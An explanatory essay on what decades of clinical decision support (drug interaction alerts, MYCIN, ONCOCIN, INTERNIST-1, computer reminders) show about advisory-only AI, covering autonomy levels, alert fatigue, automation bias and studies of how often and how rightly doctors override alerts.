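# What clinical decision support alerts show about AI that only advises

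## What does it mean for a system only to advise?

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient as they make a decision. It may warn that a new drug will react badly with one the patient already takes, or point out that someone recovering from a joint replacement has no order for medicine to prevent blood clots. Hospitals have used such software for about fifty years. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety network, reports that by 2017 more than 90% of hospitals had electronic records with some form of it.

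Clinical decision support software is usually advisory-only. It can recommend or warn but cannot act, so a person makes the decision and carries it out. Many plans for using AI in medicine and other high-stakes work now include the same arrangement, generally as a safeguard. How much protection it provides depends on what people do with the advice, which hospital computers have recorded for decades.

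### One prescription

A doctor might choose trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, to treat a urinary infection in a patient who has for years taken warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The combination can cause bleeding. *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a 2023 review, gives two likely mechanisms: the antibiotic inhibits an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting.

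The doctor types the order into a computerised order entry system. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019) defines this as any system in which clinicians place orders electronically and the orders go directly to the recipient, which here is the pharmacy. Pharmacists traditionally check for interactions when they dispense the drug, but electronic ordering allows a check while the doctor is still prescribing.

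Designers choose when that check runs. HL7, the standards body for exchanging health data, publishes a specification for connecting patient records to advice services. HL7's *Order Sign* describes a check that runs when the clinician is ready to sign an order that has its dose, quantity and route but is still a draft. The record system sends the draft to the advice service, which should answer in about half a second.

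In between, the system runs a rule. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in Boston that compared each new prescription with the patient's active medications, using about 5,000 interaction rules. In HL7's *Arden Syntax*, a language for writing such rules, each module holds the knowledge for a single decision in labelled slots. For the warfarin patient, the "evoke" slot would name the trigger (a new order for the antibiotic), "data" would fetch the medication list, "logic" would test whether warfarin is on it, and "action" would display a warning. A rule this simple doesn't check how serious the infection is or whether the doctor already plans extra blood tests.

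Then the alert appears. The Boston system sorted interactions into three levels. For a life-threatening pair (Level 1), the doctor could not continue without discontinuing the interacting drug. For a pair likely to cause serious injury (Level 2), the system interrupted the doctor, who had to either cancel the order or override the alert. Less serious interactions (Level 3) produced a notice that did not interrupt the doctor. Warfarin with this antibiotic was a Level 2 pair. The message named the interaction, linked to a reference text and often suggested a course of action.

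Doctors accept the advice by cancelling. To go ahead, they must choose a reason from a short menu: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or other. They can also order follow-up laboratory tests from the same screen.

Finally, the computer stores the doctor's response. Under HL7's *CDS Hooks*, the record system can report to the advice service whether the doctor accepted or overrode the advice, when, and why. It sends no report if the doctor ignores the message, partly because the doctor may still act on it later.

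### Alerts, hard stops and overrides

An alert is a warning or reminder that the system shows without being asked. An interruptive alert, such as the Level 2 alert, halts the user's work until the user answers or dismisses it. A hard stop blocks the action, and the user cannot simply dismiss it.

Hospitals choose how forceful an alert should be, and their choices can differ even for the same two drugs. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a "nearly hard-stop" alert that the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania built for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, a doctor had to telephone the pharmacist or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was there to prevent a particular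 kind of pneumonia. In Boston, a doctor in the same position only had to pick a reason from the menu.

Studies define "hard stop" differently, which makes them harder to compare. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021) uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. By that definition, Boston's Level 2 alert was also a hard stop, although a doctor could get past it in seconds. The narrower meaning is more useful here because an alert that can take a choice away is not quite advice, even though it cannot prescribe anything.

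An override means going ahead despite an alert or a recommendation. A doctor can override an alert and still take part of its advice. Selecting "will adjust dose as recommended" on the Boston menu does this, but it is still logged as an override. The log also records only what the doctor intended, so researchers have to check the patient's chart to find out whether anyone then adjusted the dose or ordered the blood test. For this reason, expert reviewers in the better studies judge whether each override was clinically justified, and it counts as appropriate if they think it was.

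Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how common the danger is as well as on how good the rule is, so a rule that catches most dangerous orders can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors write 10,000 orders and 100 are dangerous. A rule catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe orders, which is 495. The doctors see 585 alerts, and 90 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 15%.

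An alert can be pharmacologically correct and still be useless for a particular patient. The interaction rule is literally correct whenever both drugs are on the medication list. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, describes alerts as having a low positive predictive value when clinicians would not consider many of them relevant.

### Advice on request and advice unasked

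Alerts get most of the attention, but they are only one of several kinds of decision support. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government office for health information technology, also lists order sets for particular conditions, summaries of patient data, clinical guidelines and reference materials. Many of these appear only when a clinician opens them. Similarly, a doctor who types a question into a large language model, an AI model trained on text that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language, is choosing to consult it.

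Advice on request takes up a doctor's attention only when the doctor wants it, but it doesn't help with errors the doctor hasn't thought of. A doctor who looks up warfarin interactions already suspects one. An alert can reach a doctor who suspects nothing, which is the main reason for having it, but it also interrupts every doctor who knew about the interaction and had planned for it.

An interruptive alert forces a response, which can be counted, but someone who reads an answer on a screen and then does something else may leave no evidence.

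The timing of unrequested advice also matters. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes triggers for when a clinician opens a patient's record, selects an order or signs it. At signing, the software has every detail it could need, but by then the clinician has probably decided and may already have told the patient.

### From advice to action

A system that only advises can take on more than an advisory role in small steps. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for placing a system along this progression. Their two main criteria are whether the software has authority to carry out an action and whether a person authorises that action in each case. The last column of the table below applies each level to the warfarin patient.

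| Level | Name | What the software does | With the warfarin patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supplies information | Shows a reference page on warfarin |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends or warns | Warns about this order and suggests a different antibiotic |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits for a person to authorise it | Fills in the order for the other antibiotic, ready to sign |
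| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval case by case | Orders a clotting test whenever a doctor prescribes the pair |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Changes the warfarin dose from week to week as results arrive |

A level of autonomy applies to a task and an action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels at once. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025) argue for deliberately combining levels, with the software handling some patients' cases alone and only supporting the clinician on the rest.

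A system's level also doesn't depend on how capable the software is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A hand-written rule from the 1980s and a current language model can both be at A1. Liu and Liu's scale is a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

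Most of the worry about autonomy concerns the step from A2 to A3, where software begins to act without a person approving each action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) puts its critical transition there, at the move from advisory support to delegated execution. That is reasonable, since at A3 nobody looks at the order before it takes effect. But Liu and Liu also mark a boundary one step earlier, between A1 and A2, which is easier to miss because the doctor still signs the order at both levels.

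A finished order changes the work a doctor does before signing. A doctor who reads "consider another antibiotic" has to pick the drug, the dose and the frequency, and so thinks about the patient again. If the order is already written, the doctor only has to check it. Checking properly means reconstructing the reasoning behind the order, and nothing on the screen requires that. The doctor can agree with one click, but has to write an order from scratch to disagree. Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A signature makes the authorisation explicit, but it is much harder to know whether it was informed.

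Ordinary alerts crossed this boundary some time ago. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the doctor's chosen painkiller by default and offers an order for naproxen in its place. Under HL7's specification, a message may carry suggestions with ready-made changes to the patient's orders, and a user who selects a suggestion selects every change in it. The specification also includes "system actions", which the hospital's software may apply without showing them to the user. The same standard can therefore carry plain advice, prepared orders and automatic action, and how far a hospital's system goes depends partly on how it is configured.

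Prepared orders prevent mistakes by being legible, complete and standardised, which is why decision support has long suggested default doses. They also spare doctors from retyping a sound recommendation, which they may do wrongly. But a prepared order is just as easy to accept when it is wrong.

### Four assumptions

Limiting a system to advice is a safeguard only if four assumptions hold about the people who use it and the institutions they work in. The evidence from hospitals tests each assumption.

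Advice has an effect only if people pay attention to it, and an alert that nobody reads just adds a click. The main threat is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, pay less attention even to important ones. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes busy clinicians becoming desensitised in this way. If that is right, hospitals can't judge an alert entirely on its own merits, because each weak warning they add makes the strong ones easier to miss.

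Doctors must also be able to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor follows a share *g* of the good advice and a share *b* of the bad. The doctor's judgement adds something only to the extent that *g* is larger than *b*. If the doctor accepts everything, both shares are 1 and the software is in effect making the decisions. If the doctor dismisses everything, both are 0 and the software has no effect. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, which raises *b*, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor used to alerts may take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong. Even with better software, advice is most valuable where the doctor knows least, which is also where the doctor is least able to notice that it is wrong.

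The third assumption is that people stay able to work without the system. This matters because computers fail, and because a clinician who can no longer manage alone is also a poor judge of the computer's recommendations. The relevant measure is unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task with the system switched off. Deskilling is a fall in unassisted performance caused by working with assistance. PSNet's primer on order entry lists overdependence on the technology among the unintended consequences of computerised ordering. Deskilling could build up slowly, so a trial lasting a few months might miss it.

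Last, the person responsible for a decision must have the time to consider the advice, enough information to question it, and the authority to refuse it. Hospitals do not always give all three to the same person. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) examined the reasons that staff at two Saudi hospitals gave for overriding alerts. Some had typed "allowed by doctor", which suggests that the person answering the alert had not made the decision. Responsibility becomes harder to assign with more capable systems. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that AI upends the traditional ways of assigning fault for a wrong diagnosis or treatment. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing rules do not clearly define how much human review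 is enough to be meaningful, or who should answer for the harm when an action supported by AI injures a patient.

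## Why did doctors not use the early expert systems?

The first programs to advise doctors were designed to do far more than issue alerts. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules or tables and use it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for severe infections. It gave good advice, but no hospital ever used it in routine care.

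### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN had about 450 if-then rules, plus roughly 1,000 facts in tables. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, prints one of the simplest rules:

SEX OF PT IS MALE → PREGNANCY OF PT IS NO

"PT" is the patient. The program mostly used its rules backwards, a method called backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as deciding whether a particular bacterium was a likely cause, and looked up the rules that could settle it. Each rule had conditions, and any condition the program could not yet confirm became a new goal with rules of its own. If a rule depended on whether the patient was pregnant, MYCIN would look for rules about pregnancy, find the one above, and need the patient's sex. When it reached a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor. (The team later made the pregnancy rule run as soon as the doctor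 entered the sex, because otherwise the program could waste questions on male patients and look stupid.)

Few medical rules are as certain as that one, so a rule could carry a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. The team asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion *h* once they knew the evidence *e*. For supporting evidence, the answer roughly approximated

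(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

Suppose a specialist gives a bacterium a 20% chance before seeing a test result and 60% afterwards (these numbers are invented). The chance rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the certainty factor is 0.5, meaning that the result removed half of the remaining doubt. MYCIN dropped a line of reasoning if its support was 0.2 or less, mainly so that the doctor had fewer questions to answer.

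The builders later admitted that their theoretical case for certainty factors was flawed, since each factor mixed the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an infection untreated. This mattered little in practice, because the program's advice hardly changed if a rule's factor was 0.7 instead of 0.8.

### A blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

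Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, averaging 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable infection, which was true of only three of the five specialists.

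The result supports the claim that MYCIN's advice was about as good as a specialist's, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the best specialist, who trailed it by two ratings out of 80. The experts also disagreed with each other. In one case, four chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Yu and colleagues deliberately tested the quality of the advice separately from everything else that affects whether people use it, so the test did not include busy doctors working at a terminal. They listed acceptability to doctors as a question still to answer.

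### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

The team that built MYCIN never put it on the wards, so strictly speaking, doctors never rejected it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the team's book, explains that they expected doctors to find it unacceptable "for mundane reasons".

One reason was that doctors felt no need for a system to help them choose antibiotics. Studies had found that they often chose badly, but most seemed satisfied with their choices.

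The larger obstacle was that using MYCIN took more work than telephoning a specialist. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that the doctor had to retype, although other Stanford computers already held them. A doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until the program prompted for it. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

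MYCIN's builders also mention that it became outdated, although this was more a result of its abandonment than a cause. In 1979 Yu and colleagues still credited its performance partly to recommendations newer than those in any textbook. But the team had stopped developing it by late 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. Keeping MYCIN current would have required specialists to keep revising its rules indefinitely.

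Other causes had little to do with doctors. Two of the project's infection specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program's medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer designs. The program also needed a kind of computer that hospitals didn't have. Nobody ran the trial, so we can't know how much each obstacle would have mattered. The builders themselves concluded that they had been naive to believe in a "better mousetrap" theory, in which a program that solves an important problem well will spread by itself.

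### Replacing a form

Their next system, ONCOCIN, was an attempt to fix these problems. It helped doctors follow the complicated treatment plans, or protocols, used in chemotherapy trials. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe its two main parts in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, a "Reasoner" that applied the rules and an "Interviewer" that handled the interaction with the doctor.

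Cancer doctors at Stanford already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN replaced the paper with the same form on a screen, which doctors could complete in any order, with most blanks optional. As the doctor typed, ONCOCIN's Reasoner worked out a treatment plan that the doctor could accept or change. The plan was usually ready by the time the form was complete. A session took five to seven minutes, and getting the advice required almost no extra work. The system became even more attractive when the team added a printer that produced the doctor's progress note, which doctors otherwise had to dictate.

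ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment, went into limited use in the clinic in May 1981. Doctors soon made two complaints that designers of later alerts would also hear. The first version interrupted them with requests for information that was not on the form, and it made them justify even tiny changes to a recommended dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team moved the extra questions to a later part of the form, made them optional, and stopped asking about clinically insignificant changes.

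ONCOCIN is evidence that doctors will use an advisory system if it fits into work they already do, but it was used in favourable conditions. It covered a few cancers in one clinic, oncologists there had helped design it, and a member of staff was on hand whenever it was running. Few hospital tasks come with a written protocol and a form that already collects most of the data a computer needs.

### The "Greek Oracle"

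Another group, at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to cover all of internal medicine. The project began in 1971, according to Miller (2010) in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*. By 1982 its program, INTERNIST-1, had taken 15 person-years of work and covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 symptoms, signs and test results.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program scored diseases against each other. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, depending on how strongly the finding suggested it. It lost up to 30 points for each expected finding that the patient did not have, and up to 40 for each important finding that it left unexplained. The program then compared the leading disease only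 with others that explained the same findings, and chose it if it led by at least 90 points. Otherwise the program asked more questions.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal 35. The comparison favoured the program, because the group had excluded every case with a major diagnosis missing from its tables, leaving 19 of 42 cases. They concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

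Using it was also laborious. In the sample consultation that they published, the user typed 65 findings in the program's own vocabulary before it asked its first question. (A language model accepts a case described in ordinary prose, which removes this particular burden.)

Eight years later, two of INTERNIST-1's developers argued that its basic conception had been wrong. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) wrote that an over-ambitious model of what a diagnostic system should do had helped to keep doctors away. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts and waits passively for the answer. That wastes what the doctor knows about the patient and leaves the doctor only to accept or reject the verdict. Their successor program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), reused INTERNIST-1's knowledge as a reference that doctors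 could search and explore while doing the reasoning themselves.

This was the developers' considered opinion, not an experimental result. It fits MYCIN well, since MYCIN's builders also regretted that doctors could not steer the conversation. But ONCOCIN also worked out a complete answer, and doctors used it. The time an oracle takes may deter doctors as much as the passive role it gives them.

QMR still gave advice only on request, so it could not help a doctor who suspected nothing. Diagnostic programs in general did not become much more useful over the next decade. *Clinical Decision Support in Ambulatory Care*, a 1999 survey of the field by Overhage, Tierney and McDonald, cites a review in which only one in five studies of such programs found better outcomes for patients.

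### Reminders instead of consultations

A much simpler system had been running in Indianapolis since the early 1970s. Clement McDonald, a doctor there, assumed that his colleagues mostly knew what to do but sometimes forgot. His computer searched patients' records for situations that called for action and printed a short suggestion for the doctor to read at the visit. If a patient was taking a diuretic, for example, it suggested checking their blood potassium. The doctor didn't have to use a computer at all.

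In *Protocol-based computer reminders*, McDonald (1976) tested 390 reminder protocols in an outpatient clinic. One group of doctors received reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped. Doctors took the recommended action in 51% of cases with reminders and 22% without. In *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events*, McDonald (1976) reported an earlier trial in a diabetes clinic, where reminders about overdue tests raised the response rate from 11% to 36%.

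McDonald concluded that the missed actions came more from the limits of human attention than from ignorance. *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, a later commentary by Tang, attributes them to "human frailty, not ignorance or greed". Two of the experiment's results support this. The improvement disappeared soon after the reminders stopped, whereas doctors who had not known a rule should have learned it from the reminders and kept following it. Doctors at every level of training responded about twice as often with reminders, but if the problem had been missing knowledge, the least experienced should have gained the most.

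More evidence came from a two-year randomised trial reported in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984). The trial compared what doctors had intended to do in particular situations with what they did. Intentions moderately predicted actions among doctors who received reminders, but not among those who didn't. This is what one would expect if reminders mainly help people carry out their own plans.

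Attention can't be the whole explanation. In 1976 doctors still didn't take the recommended action in about half of the cases where the computer had just reminded them. Some disagreed with the rule. *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), which reports a further trial, describes "strong rejoinders" that doctors wrote on the printed reports. Some thought that only certain patients on diuretics needed a yearly potassium test, a position the researchers considered defensible.

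### Did doctors want explanations?

MYCIN's builders believed that doctors would not take advice from a program that could not justify it, so they let users type WHY to see the rule behind a question the program asked, or HOW to see what had led to a conclusion. They admit that for most of the 1970s this belief rested on intuition.

*An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a 1980 survey of doctors attending a two-day course on AI in medicine and a comparison group of doctors from the surrounding area. They rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advisory program. The builders of the early systems had wanted to check their own belief about this, and they took the result as confirmation. But most of the doctors had never used such a system and could only say what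 they thought they would want from one. Those who attended the course were also presumably more interested in computers than most doctors.

In the 1980 reminder trial, McDonald and colleagues added references to the medical literature to some reminders and kept copies of the articles in the clinic. They expected that doctors who disagreed with a rule would want to read the evidence. The references made no significant difference to how often doctors acted on the reminders, and nobody borrowed an article during the study.

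The trial doesn't refute MYCIN's builders, because a reference to an article doesn't explain why the program reached its conclusion about a particular patient, and a reminder to check potassium needs less defending than a treatment for meningitis. But it does show that doctors may ignore reasons even when they are available on the spot. Overhage and colleagues similarly came to believe from experience that doctors will not read several sentences of argument, and that a reminder does better with a few words of reason, such as "because of diabetes". ONCOCIN displayed brief justifications for its doses, but it also saved doctors time, and the two effects can't be separated in its early use.

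### From too little advice to too much

Reminders solved the problem of access. The computer already held the data and gave its advice unasked, so it could reach doctors who would never have logged on to MYCIN. But this also removed a natural limit on the amount of advice, since a doctor requests a half-hour consultation only when it seems worth the trouble. With automatic advice, whoever writes the rules decides the amount. Adding a rule takes its author little effort, but every doctor whose patients trigger it has to read the result.

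McDonald's system grew from 390 protocols in the 1976 experiment to 1,490 rules in the trial published in 1984. In that trial, the computer found reasons for six different actions per patient, across 12,467 patients. Doctors who received reminders responded to 49% of these, compared with 29% for doctors who did not, so even with reminders they left about half of the suggested actions undone.

By 1999 Overhage and colleagues were warning that growing records and growing medical knowledge would produce more advice than doctors could absorb, and they reported that some early adopters already had this problem. They suggested that reminders have to be correct about a third of the time for doctors to keep trusting the system. McDonald had justified reminders partly on the ground that primary-care doctors' time was already "saturated", as Tang notes, but reading the reminders also took some of that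 time.

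## How often are alerts overridden, and how often rightly?

Doctors acted on about half of McDonald's reminders, but they accept far fewer of the drug interaction alerts that hospitals later built into electronic ordering. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of these alerts. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

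Neither average describes a typical hospital. Override rates ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, and practically all of the variation in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found a similar spread in a year of data from ten US sites. Doctors overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts, but the rate was 65% at one site and 95% at two others. Almost half of the alerts came from a single site, so the 91% depends heavily on that site's rate.

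### How reviewers judge an override

To judge whether doctors were right to override, researchers usually take a sample of overrides, write criteria for each type of alert using guidelines and earlier studies, and have a pharmacist or doctor apply the criteria to each patient's chart. A second reviewer judges some or all of the same cases.

Slight and colleagues, who studied the Boston system that issued the warfarin warning, judged overrides in two stages. They first classed as inappropriate any override of a warning about certain dangerous combinations, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. That left 338 of 496 overrides, or 68.2%, as appropriate. Then they checked the charts to see whether doctors had done what they said they would do when they overrode the warning. A doctor who chose "will monitor" for a patient on warfarin, for example,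 had to order a clotting test within three weeks. That limit is generous, since the patient may have finished the antibiotic by then. Doctors had taken the necessary action in 214 of the 338 cases. If only those count, the appropriate share of all 496 overrides falls from 68% to 43%.

The sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the 68% may not hold for their colleagues.

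Reviewers who use the same criteria usually agree. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found agreement scores between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. High scores show only that reviewers applied the criteria in the same way. The criteria could still be wrong, and other teams write different ones.

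This is probably one reason the results vary so widely. In the studies collected by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranges from 3.2% to more than 90%. The 3.2% matches the result from a large hospital in Leuven, Belgium, described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022). Pharmacists there reviewed 14,320 overrides of "very severe" interaction alerts and recommended a change in 453 cases. This measure counts an override as inappropriate only if a pharmacist thought it worth raising with the doctor.

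Even similar studies can disagree about how many overrides are appropriate. Several of Slight's collaborators also worked on a broader study of outpatient alerts from the same three years. According to Poly and colleagues, that study classed only 12% of drug interaction overrides as appropriate, compared with 68% in Slight's study. Differences in samples and criteria must account for much of the gap, since the doctors' decisions are unlikely to have differed that much.

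### Differences between types of alert

The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list. (The ranges in their abstract differ slightly for some types.)

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
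| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Prescribers are usually right to override drug allergy alerts. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and Seger, 2016) analysed more than 150,000 alerts. Prescribers overrode about four in five, and reviewers considered at least 94% of the overrides appropriate.

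Doctors in a Boston hospital's intensive care units often overrode allergy warnings about acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common painkiller. In 99 of these cases, the drug exactly matched an allergy in the patient's record, but 89 of those recorded allergies were to products that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The software could not tell which ingredient had caused the reaction, so it could warn about acetaminophen when the other drug was responsible.

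Doctors' overrides of kidney alerts seem to be appropriate much less often, at least in outpatient care. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* that prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts and that only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's patient safety agency, concludes that whether overrides are appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

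### How many alerts do doctors wrongly dismiss?

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that prescribers at a 793-bed hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The other 40% were not, so prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly 29% of all the alerts.

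The same team's earlier outpatient study, the one with the 12% figure for drug interactions, gives a fuller picture. Doctors placed about two million medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. They overrode 82,889 of these, or 52.6%. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate. If that holds for all of them, the alerts divide up as follows:

- Doctors accepted about 74,600 alerts (47%).
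- They rightly overrode about 43,900 (28%).
- They wrongly overrode about 39,000 (25%).

So doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the alerts they saw. This estimate is rough because the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts, and the total depends on how well the 600 cases reflect the actual mix of alert types.

Doctors at the Leuven hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts, far more than the American outpatient doctors did. Yet if the pharmacists' reviews are representative, the Leuven doctors wrongly dismissed only about 3% of all alerts. The pharmacists used a more lenient measure, but the Leuven doctors may well still have made fewer bad overrides than the American doctors.

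### What an override rate measures

An override rate mixes together false alerts, justified exceptions to sound rules, and warnings that the doctor should have heeded. Let *p* be the alerts' positive predictive value, and let *g* and *b* again be the shares of good and bad advice that doctors follow. Then

override rate = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The best possible user of an alert system and a useless one can have the same override rate. Suppose 15% of alerts are correct, as in the invented example of dangerous orders. A perfect doctor follows every correct alert and overrides the other 85%. A doctor who cancels 15% of the flagged orders at random, without reading the alerts, also overrides 85%.

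The override rate doesn't measure the quality of the software, since a low rate could mean either that the alerts are good or that doctors accept bad ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study, is unusual because reviewers also examined alerts that doctors had not overridden. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of the alerts they accepted were irrelevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are presumably better. Still, a doctor who gives up a sound prescription because of an irrelevant alert may leave the patient with a worse drug, and anyone judging the software by its override rate would count this as a success.

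The share of appropriate overrides is more informative, but it too depends on the alerts. The Boston intensive care units replaced their in-house record system with a commercial one in 2015. Reviewers judged 27% of kidney alert overrides appropriate under the old system and 87.5% under the new one. The share rose because the alerts were worse, not because doctors had become more careful. Staff had tailored the old alerts to be as specific as possible, whereas about half of the new overrides that reviewers examined were of clinically insignificant warnings about electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium.

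In the same units, by contrast, doctors overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers judged just 3 of the 21 overrides they examined (14%) appropriate, but that means only 18 were bad. When alerts are good and doctors accept nearly all of them, most of the few overrides are likely to be mistakes.

One type of alert can also be mostly useless but occasionally important. About half of the alerts in Leuven warned that a patient was on two drugs that prevent blood clots, which together can cause bleeding. The software searched for interacting orders up to seven days before and after each new one, so it often flagged patients who were switching from one drug to the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found 88 in which the patient really was on both drugs. In those cases, a doctor had dismissed a correct warning but later accepted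 the same advice from a pharmacist.

Van De Sijpe and colleagues also surveyed the hospital's doctors. Only about one in ten replied, but 88% of those who did rated the interaction alerts at least moderately useful, so doctors can find alerts useful even when they override most of them. Fifty-six doctors named the alert about two anti-clotting drugs as one of the least useful, while 53 named it as one of the most useful.

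### "Will monitor"

The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts may not reliably separate good overrides from bad ones, because a doctor usually gives a reason to get past the alert and may not choose it with much care. Hospitals collect these reasons partly to improve their alerts and partly to have a record if a patient later sues.

At the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied, "will monitor" and similar promises made up about 40% of all recorded reasons for overriding alerts, even though only half of the sites offered them. The menus were often poor. One site offered 100 choices, and seven sites had at least one that made no sense for a drug interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose these irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times. The researchers did not collect reasons that doctors typed themselves, partly because their earlier work found that such entries sometimes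 contained passwords.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covered 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of them and recorded no reason for 37.7% of the overrides.

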